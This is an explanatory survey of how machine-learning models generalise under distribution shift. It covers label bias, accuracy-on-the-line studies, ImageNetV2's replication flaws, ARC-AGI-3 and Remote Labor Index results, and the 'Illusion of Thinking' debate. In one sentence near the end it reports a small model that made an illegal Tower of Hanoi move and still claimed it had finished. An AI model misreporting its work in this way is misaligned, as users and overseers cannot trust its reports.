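Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model more information about each person can make it worse at predicting the real goal. Their main example is a court that wants to predict crime but has data only on arrests. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a tenth in another, and one person from each has a single past arrest. The person from the lightly policed neighbourhood has probably committed more offences, say six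 a year against four, but has fewer expected new arrests, 0.6 a year against 2. A model that knows the neighbourhoods therefore predicts arrests better than one that doesn't, but wrongly ranks the person from the heavily policed neighbourhood as the higher risk.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general condition under which leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome. Suppose the model's prediction changes linearly with the input. Leaving it out helps if, among people whose other inputs are the same, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Developers can check the link with the proxy in their data. They usually can't check the link with the true outcome, because they chose the proxy for lack of data on that outcome, so they have to rely on what they know about how the police work.

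## The view that broader training removes most failures

Most of the failing systems described so far learned a single task from narrow data. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues tested was trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, and the parcel model was trained on data from a few depots. Optimists accept that such systems learn shortcuts, but propose training on so many kinds of data that shortcuts no longer work. They expect general-purpose models, which learn from a vast range of material, to handle new situations much better than the older systems did.

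### Why variety helps

Suppose the parcel firm adds records from depots whose codes have nothing to do with punctuality. Half of all parcels still arrive late, and the model's only information about each depot is whether its code is high or low. As before, the code rule is right for 95% of parcels at the old depots, and the distance rule is right for 80% everywhere. At the added depots, the code rule is right for only half. The best combined rule still gives distance a weight of about 1.4.

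| Share of records from added depots | Code right, all records | Weight of the code | Combined rule right at a new depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.9 | 50% |
| 20% | 86% | 1.8 | 50% |
| 40% | 77% | 1.2 | 80% |
| 80% | 59% | 0.4 | 80% |

When the two cues disagree, the combined rule follows the code until the added depots supply a third of the records, and distance after that. Below that share, it does no better than guessing at a new depot. Broader training did not require anyone to notice that the code was a shortcut, which is a large advantage over remedies that require someone to identify the bad cue first.

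However, the added variety has to affect the shortcut. Researchers often study this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted so that colour predicts the right answer in some environments and the wrong one in another. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that accuracy in the worst environment stayed far below the typical figure when researchers added a training environment where colour also predicted the right answer. It came much closer to the typical figure when colour predicted the wrong answer in the added environment.

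More data can also help. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), networks trained in the ordinary way on 500 pictures of this kind scored 69% on shifted pictures, while a network given only grey pictures, which could not use colour, scored 82%. With 2,000 training pictures, the scores were 90% and 93%. A plausible reason is that the networks learned the digits' shapes better, so they gained less from using colour.

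*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether training on some shortcuts protects a model against others, using two models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers trained the models further on examples with misleading cues, then tested them on kinds of cue left out of the training. The more kinds of cue the models had trained on, the better they did on the new kinds. They also got worse on ordinary pictures, possibly because they had learned a new shortcut, that the obvious answer is usually wrong.

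### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for this view comes from comparing many models at once. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares 204 models that classify photographs. The models had learned from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and were also tested on photographs collected separately. One of these test sets, ImageNetV2, repeats the original collection process. All the standard models did worse on it than on the original test, although people do about equally well on both. But the models' ranking barely changed, and a model's score on the original test predicted its score on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

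This makes it easy to mistake a better model for a more robust one. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new data, but it lost far more on the way. They therefore define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{new}(f) - L\big(\mathrm{acc}_{old}(f)\big)$$

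where L is the new accuracy that the trend among standard models predicts from a given old accuracy. A model on the trend line has ρ = 0, and a model that copes unusually well with the shift lies above it.

Of the techniques compared, only training on more diverse data raised ρ on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Two networks trained on the same 300 million images from Google had ρ values of +1.1 and −0.23. Some models trained on a hundred times the usual data gained nothing, so the number of examples predicted the gain poorly.

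In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to other tasks, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. The trend became a straight line when they rescaled accuracy with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On the satellite images, the line explained 98% of the differences between 162 models. Old and new methods fell on the same line, and training longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along it.

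Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by weights θ, adds up the results and answers according to the sign. Suppose the two classes have average inputs +μ and −μ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ around them. The classifier's accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{old} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\,\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

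In the new setting, the averages shrink by a factor α, the noise grows by a factor γ, and the averages also move a distance β in a random direction Δ:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{new} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu + \beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\,\sigma\,\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

An image has thousands of inputs, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to θ. The term with Δ is therefore close to zero, which leaves

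$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{new}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{old})$$

With α/γ = 0.7, a model that scores 80% on familiar data scores 72% on the new data. Scores of 90%, 95% and 99% on familiar data correspond to 82%, 88% and 95% on the new data. Accuracy on the new data rises with accuracy on familiar data, but the 99% model still makes about five times as many errors on the new data as on the familiar data.

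The derivation depends on the shift being unrelated to the model. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can disappear if someone who knows the models picks the direction of the shift. A shortcut has the same effect without an adversary. When the depot code stops predicting lateness, the data change in the direction the model relies on, so θ·Δ is large.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where scores on old and new data did not fall on a line. Models that scored 95% on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a hospital outside the training data. Pretraining on ImageNet raised scores on both old and new data in the satellite task but left the models on the same line, while in the wildlife task it put them on a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows animals from many angles,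 which helps with a new camera position, whereas satellites always look down.

Optimists conclude that developers should usually just build a better general model. This fits the results of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), in which carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as special methods for finding stable cues.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

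In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent which adapts well to enough different changes must have learned which things in its environment cause which, and how strongly. An optimist about broader training can take this to mean that shortcuts have limits, because a system that relied on them could not have adapted so widely.

The proof recovers causal facts from the points at which the agent's decisions change. Suppose an agent predicts whether parcels will be late and always makes the best prediction. We tell it that each parcel will meet roadworks with probability p, and that otherwise the firm will make sure the parcel arrives on time. Roadworks make 85% of parcels late, so the chance of lateness is 0.85 × p. The best prediction changes from "on time" to "late" when this passes 50%, at p = 58.8%. An observer can calculate from this switching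 point alone that roadworks make 0.5/0.588 = 85% of parcels late. A similar test with clear roads gives 5%, and comparing the two figures gives the effect of roadworks. If the agent is slightly off and switches somewhere between 55% and 63%, the observer learns only that the figure for roadworks is between 79% and 91%. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that when the agent's regret (how far it falls short of the best possible decisions) is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it.

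The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must cope with changes to every variable that affects the outcome, including ones it cannot observe.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because whatever an agent needs to handle known changes it also needs for unknown ones.
- The agent's decision must not affect the outcome it is trying to predict. This rules out the pneumonia case, where sending patients home changes their treatment. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove this condition.
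- The best decision must depend on the environment, and the result can fail in rare, finely balanced environments.

A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), adds that an agent that optimises only for the next step can act perfectly without learning how its actions change the world. So success at short tasks is weaker evidence of understanding than success at long ones.

The theorem shows that an adaptable agent must have causal knowledge. It doesn't show that broad training produces adaptability or causal knowledge, and Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. In a prediction task, for example, records of X and Y alone usually can't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and an agent needs to know this to handle every shift in either variable.

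Some evidence suggests that networks do learn more than surface patterns. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which a small language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training.

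### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

Recent tests of general-purpose models bear more directly on the optimists' case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who between them could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it. The score compares a model's number of moves with this baseline, so solving a level with many wasted moves earns less than working out the rules quickly.

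| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

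The two setups differ in how much of its earlier work the model can use. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface and keeps only the model's written notes between moves. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the official setup at the time, the model lost its reasoning after each move and had to work out the game afresh, and in long games it also lost its oldest moves. Turning on the two memory settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

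The gap is therefore mostly about memory. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of a strange game, but it doesn't always write down what it will need twenty moves later. The gap is also an example of distribution shift. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, and when that reasoning is removed, the conditions no longer match training and the score drops by 37 points. A company that builds its own software around the model could make the same mistake of removing the earlier reasoning.

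Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the adapted setup is proprietary and closed to rival developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a different standard from ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who rules out setups built for the test or containing knowledge of it but accepts general settings that every customer can use. By that standard, the 100% is a fair result.

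The games are new to the player, but they are all of one kind, and 25 of them are public, so developers know the format. Their rules never change during play, and everything that matters is on the screen. ARC Prize notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which had almost completed ARC-AGI-3 two months earlier. So a model can do very well on unfamiliar games and still fall short on about four freelance projects out of five. Even so, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%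 in about a year is very hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only repeat familiar patterns.

### Large groups that the average hides

If models that do better in a familiar setting also do better everywhere else, shortcuts are not much of a worry. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do. In an invented example of how an average could mislead, three models score 70%, 80% and 90% in the familiar setting, and the new setting has 40% type A cases and 60% type B.

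| Accuracy at home | Type A | Type B | All new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 72% | 63% |
| 80% | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 64% | 74% |

Overall accuracy rises with accuracy at home, just as the line predicts, but on most of the new cases the better models do worse.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for groups like type B without knowing in advance what the cases in them would have in common. For each image in the new setting, they recorded which models classified it correctly. They then looked for a set of S images on which accuracy was as negatively correlated as possible with accuracy at home:

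$$\min_{s}\;\mathrm{corr}\Big(a,\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_j s_j z_j\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

Here a is the list of the models' home accuracies on the probit scale. The list z_j has a 1 for each model that was right about image j and a 0 for each that was wrong, and s_j is 1 if the search selects image j and 0 otherwise. The actual calculation also applies the probit to accuracy on the selected images. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the search lets s_j take values between 0 and 1, adjusts them gradually and penalises sets of the wrong size.

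The chest X-ray experiment used 1,800 models trained on four public collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. The new setting was a fifth collection of 71,433 images from a single institution. The table gives the correlation between accuracy in the original setting and accuracy on three kinds of subset.

| Images in the subset | Chosen by the search | Chosen at random | Most often misclassified |
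|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

On one set of about three-quarters of the X-rays, models that did better on data like their training data tended to do worse. For 55,000 images, one of the paper's plots gives −0.60 instead of −0.46. The largest such sets covered about half of the new cases in a collection of online comments, 25% to 40% of those in tissue slides, and only 6% of those in a set of drawings and photographs of objects.

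In the comparison columns, random subsets show the usual positive correlation, so using fewer images does not reverse it. The hardest images mostly show a correlation near zero or a positive one, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the reversal either. For chest X-rays the evidence is less clear, since the hardest 5,000 images show a moderate negative correlation.

### Whether the search could create the groups

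A search through 71,433 images for the worst possible pattern will find one even in pure noise. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using 60% of the models, tuned the search with another 20% and calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. The pattern held in those last models, which it would not have done if it had come from accidental mistakes by particular models. It also held, though more weakly, when the models in the search and the final check had quite different designs. An older test set shows how choosing images by one model's mistakes can distort a trend. It contains only photographs that one particular network got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that weaker networks scored close to chance on it while stronger ones improved steeply, a bend in the trend that came from the choice of images.

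The pattern is therefore real, but it need not come from shortcuts. Wrong labels would also produce it. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a model that classifies 90% of X-rays correctly will usually give the right answer and be marked wrong, so it scores about 10% on such images. A model that classifies 70% correctly scores about 30%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a simple classifier, noisy data combined with irrelevant inputs can be enough to make the models that are more accurate on the original data less accurate on shifted data.

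The size of the groups is also less alarming than it looks, because a correlation measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large. In a group of 100 images, for example, 95 might be so easy that every model gets them right, while the other 5 have wrong labels. The 90% model would score 95.5 and the 70% model 96.5. The correlation across such models would be perfectly negative, even though these two differ by only one point. The search can fill a group with images that make little difference, so a group of 55,000 may contain far fewer images on which the better models do worse.

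Salaudeen and colleagues found some evidence of a medical pattern in the selected X-rays. Of the patients in them, 68% had a disorder of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all patients in the new collection, and the mix of sexes and races also differed. A hospital that switched to a model with better average performance might therefore serve some of these patients worse. Before switching, it could compare the two models on each group of patients it can identify.

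Broadly trained models did not show the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that had learned from general collections of pictures and text, without training them further on the X-rays. The models with better home scores also did better on the selected images, with a correlation of at least 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that broader training removes the failure, because the two sets of X-rays were either equally new to these models or both already in their training data.

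Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many tests of robustness cannot detect reliance on shortcuts, because the shortcuts still work in the new data. If the cows in the new photographs also stand on grass, a network that detects grass does well on both sets. Accuracy on the two sets then rises together across models, a pattern called accuracy on the line. According to an earlier paper from the same line of work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the misleading cue reverses or becomes much weaker in the new data.

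Optimists can fairly reply that if grass goes with cows in nearly every place where people will use the network, relying on grass does little harm, and a test designed to penalise it exaggerates the danger. Choosing only benchmarks where accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict accuracy on new data would guarantee bad results. The disagreement is about how often cues reverse in real use, which varies by application. Cows rarely appear on beaches, but the share of patients with pneumonia often differs between hospitals.

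### The objection in principle

Some critics think no test score could settle whether broader training removes most failures. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith restate their case that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems that never settle into a stable pattern, so past data cannot be a fair sample of the future.

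They call such processes non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many cases differs from what happens along one path through time. They borrow an example from the economist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player who keeps playing gains 50% about as often as they lose 40%, and √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, so they lose about 5% a round. Someone who studied only the average would expect a player to gain money over many rounds, when the player would probably lose it.

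Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a fixed test cannot show adaptation, because a high score measures performance only on the distribution the test came from. They add that errors in several well-known benchmarks have inflated scores, but concede that faulty tests don't prove the ability is missing.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a test gives no guarantee, but driving tests and medical exams are still useful because passing makes good performance later more likely. Humans learn from the past in the same changing world, so if a shifting distribution were enough to rule out adaptation, humans couldn't adapt either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that human brains respond adequately to new situations without preparation and that nobody can model how. That is a separate claim, and the mathematics of averages doesn't support it. Their own example is also easy to predict for anyone who knows the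 two multipliers, although they deny that real complex systems are so simple.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail if evaluators keep replacing their tests with material the models have never seen. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this, because the scored games are not the public ones and players have to discover the rules for themselves. In eight months, scores on it rose from under 1% to 70% or 100%, depending on the setup. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that games with fixed rules are not the kind of complex system they mean, and ARC Prize's own caution about its games partly supports this. Freelance projects are harder to dismiss in this way, because clients wrote them for their own purposes and no two are alike. Agents still fail on most of them, but their success rate rose sixteenfold in a year, which is hard to explain if the obstacle is one of principle.

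## The view that many reported failures are faults of measurement

Optimists about broader training and their critics both argue from test scores, but on another view the tests themselves produce many of the reported failures. The parcel firm's model can seem to fail at a new depot just because staff there define "late" more strictly, and a sepsis model can score differently at two hospitals because they define sepsis differently. People who hold this view want researchers to rule out such causes before concluding that a system cannot handle new cases.

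### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A person who says "I swimmed yesterday" has usually made a slip despite knowing the right form.

Psychologists use the distinction to compare minds. Babies drop their favourite toys, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated in the air, as if surprised. The same approach can also confirm that minds differ. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English speech, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short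 phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone applies this reasoning to image classifiers, some of which confidently label visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, which has no option like "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such a list, their choices matched the classifier's more often than chance.

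Another of Firestone's examples is less convincing. Many networks label a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as "elephant". After researchers retrained networks on pictures in which only shape predicted the answer, the networks classified by shape. Firestone takes this to mean that networks could always have used shape, though their training had not required it. But a network that needs retraining to give the right answer lacked the skill before, and its users would have got the wrong answer.

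For language models, the constraints include the prompt's format and limits on the length of the answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can tell what a mistaken person believes. On this test, a model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to a wrong one. The two memory settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 are a similar case.

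Performance can exceed competence as well as fall short of it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes an exam by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It criticises researchers who study language models for almost always looking for the cheat and rarely for the anxious student.

This view could let a developer excuse any failure as a performance problem. The developer can test the excuse by naming the constraint blamed for the failure, removing it and running the test again. Even if the excuse proves correct, it may not help the user, who depends on what the system does under the constraints of the real job.

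### Rebuilding ImageNet

The best-studied example is the image test ImageNetV2, on which every standard model did worse than on the original ImageNet test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Online workers then saw grids of 48 images and picked every image that contained a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it, called its selection frequency, roughly measures how easy the object is to recognise. For each of the 1,000 kinds of object, the researchers chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

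Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early neural network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because a test of 10,000 images measures a model's accuracy to within about one point. Overuse of the original test does not appear to explain them either. Researchers had spent years choosing models that scored well on it, so the newest models should have lost the most, but each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

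Recht and colleagues suspected that the cause was how people had selected the images. They built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, and every image in all three sets had a correct label.

| How the researchers chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
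| The ten most often picked for each object | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy depended heavily on selection frequency. But the average selection frequency was 73% in the matched set and 71% in the original test, so the matched set should have been no harder.

### How noise made the copy harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people in general would pick an image. They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If each coin is tossed ten times, a few fair coins will come up heads every time and match the rigged coins, even though they are still fair.

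Suppose there are only two kinds of image, clear ones that 90% of all workers would pick and unclear ones that 50% would pick. The original test is 80% clear because its makers had already filtered it, while the pool of new photographs is 20% clear. Ten workers see each image, and we look at the images that exactly eight of them picked, which make up 19.4% of clear images and 4.4% of unclear ones.

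| | Clear, with eight picks | Unclear, with eight picks | Clear share of images with eight picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% × 19.4% = 15.5% | 20% × 4.4% = 0.9% | 95% |
| New pool | 20% × 19.4% = 3.9% | 80% × 4.4% = 3.5% | 52% |

An image from the original test with eight picks out of ten is almost certainly clear, while one from the new pool with eight picks may well be an unclear image that was picked often by chance. Replacing the first with the second keeps the recorded frequency at 80% but makes the test harder. If we do this for every number of picks from zero to ten, the new test has the same average recorded frequency as the old one, but only 65% of its images are clear instead of 80%. A classifier that gets 85% of clear images and 35% of unclear ones right would score 75% on the old test and 68% on the new one, although its accuracy on each kind of image is the same.

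More workers reduce the problem. In a simple model with a smoother range of images, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new test is a mixture of images like the original ones and images like the unfiltered pool. The unfiltered share is

$$\frac{c}{n+c}$$

where n is the number of workers per image and c depends on how the selection frequencies in the pool are spread. With c = 4, the unfiltered share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

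The original records could not reveal the flaw, because the researchers had used them to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original workers' judgements per image, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

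### What remained of the drop

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how the models would have done if the new images had matched the old ones. Reweighting the new images by the 40 workers' judgements reduced the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgements are still noisy, and two corrections for that noise reduced the gap further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. The 3.6 figure is their main estimate, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Noise in the matching therefore accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

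The models did make more mistakes on the new images, but the conclusion that they lose 11 points or more on fresh photographs of equal difficulty mostly did not hold up. Some of the remaining gap may have a similar cause. The original images passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart, and the new ones passed only the second, so a change in workers' standards between the rounds would favour the originals.

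Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, looked at the scoring instead. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, but the standard score accepts only one answer. They found more than one valid label for about 48% of the new images and 16% of the originals. Across 315 models, accuracy dropped by 6 to 14 points on the new images under the standard score. When any valid label counted, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and below one point for 78 of the models.

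The 48% and 16% come from separate relabelling projects, so part of the difference may come from how thoroughly each one looked for extra objects. An earlier count of 1,000 images from each test found 34.4% and 30.0%. We also can't add this explanation to the one about noise, because workers may have been less likely to pick an image that showed several things.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

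The argument moved to language models in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers used puzzles because they could raise the difficulty one step at a time and check every move with a program. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take at least 31 moves and 10 take at least 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacks of blocks.

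Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks but almost always failed with 8 or more. Near the collapse, the models also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

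Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiment was at fault. The most damaging objection was that the study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked every attempt as a failure. Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves run into limits on output. At about 10 tokens (the word fragments that models write) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks in Tower of Hanoi. Some models stopped early, writing that they wanted to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right, though there were few trials.

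Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, dropping Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. In River Crossing, the models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues compared writing a program to using software in a calculus exam, where the teacher wants to know whether the student understands integration.

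Lawsen also raised the possibility that small errors add up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) likewise notes that an error rate of one in 1,000 steps, though excellent on most tests, leads to failure on tasks that take thousands of steps. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution if every move has the same risk of error.

| Disks | Moves | One error in 1,000 moves | One error in 100 moves |
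|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | under 0.01% |

Neither column matches the reported result, which was nearly perfect with 5 disks and close to zero with 8 or more. A model that solves 5 disks 95% of the time would still solve 8 disks about 66% of the time if its chance of error on each move stayed the same, so that chance must have grown with the size of the puzzle. Consistent with this, Shojaee and colleagues also observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10.

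Accumulated errors still matter even when the puzzle's size is fixed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disks renumbered at random so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves rose, and the curve fitted a model of small random errors accumulating.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it the Hanoi puzzle in stages, asking for only a few moves at a time from the current position, so the length of the answer was no longer a problem. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often cycled through legal moves without making progress.

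Results on River Crossing changed greatly once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is easier than it sounds because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The model also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the case on which the earlier models had failed, so that failure was not common to all reasoning models.

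The River Crossing results for six or more pairs were therefore worthless, but a narrower version of the Hanoi result still holds. Reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could describe how to solve the puzzle but could not carry out the method by hand for a few hundred moves. Copying errors are only part of the reason. *LEAD* (2026) sorted the errors of a similar model, o4-mini, and found that it mostly chose the wrong move in Hanoi and mostly carried out moves wrongly in the checkers puzzle. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a much smaller model that tried to put a disk on top of a smaller one at move 23 of a 7-disk puzzle, and still reported at the end that it had finished.

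None of this shows a permanent barrier. Only months after the Apple study, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a system of language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes about a million moves, without a mistake.

### Wrong labels and small samples

Errors in a test's answer key can make a good model look bad and can also hide real mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 50 of a test's 1,000 questions, so a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. Another model makes 20 real mistakes and scores 93%. Developers who know that the key has errors may attribute all 70 of its lost marks to the key. Correcting the key removes 50 of those supposed errors and makes the 20 real ones easy to see.

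Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular tests to remove wrong labels and ambiguous wording. They found that widespread label errors had been hiding unreliable behaviour. On the cleaned tests, leading models of the time still failed some simple tasks, including primary-school maths problems. In image recognition, Anzaku and colleagues cite a review of top ImageNet classifiers in which nearly half of the answers marked as mistakes correctly named something in the picture.

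Chance variation in scores can also look like a failure. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which several of the Apple researchers also worked on, turned school maths problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. It reported that models' scores varied between versions of the test and fell when the numbers changed. Some variation is unavoidable. Suppose each version has 100 problems and a model has a 90% chance of solving each one, whatever the names and numbers. Its scores will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 points, so most will be between 84 and 96.

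Averaging a model's scores over 50 versions of a test gives a figure accurate to about 0.4 points. But the original test is only one version, so a model that scored 93 on it and averages 90 on the others has not shown a clear weakness. The same small drop in many models is stronger evidence, though not as strong as it looks, because they all answered the same original questions, which may just have been easy. Changing the numbers in the questions can also make the arithmetic harder. Paired tests avoid some of these problems by changing one fact at a time.

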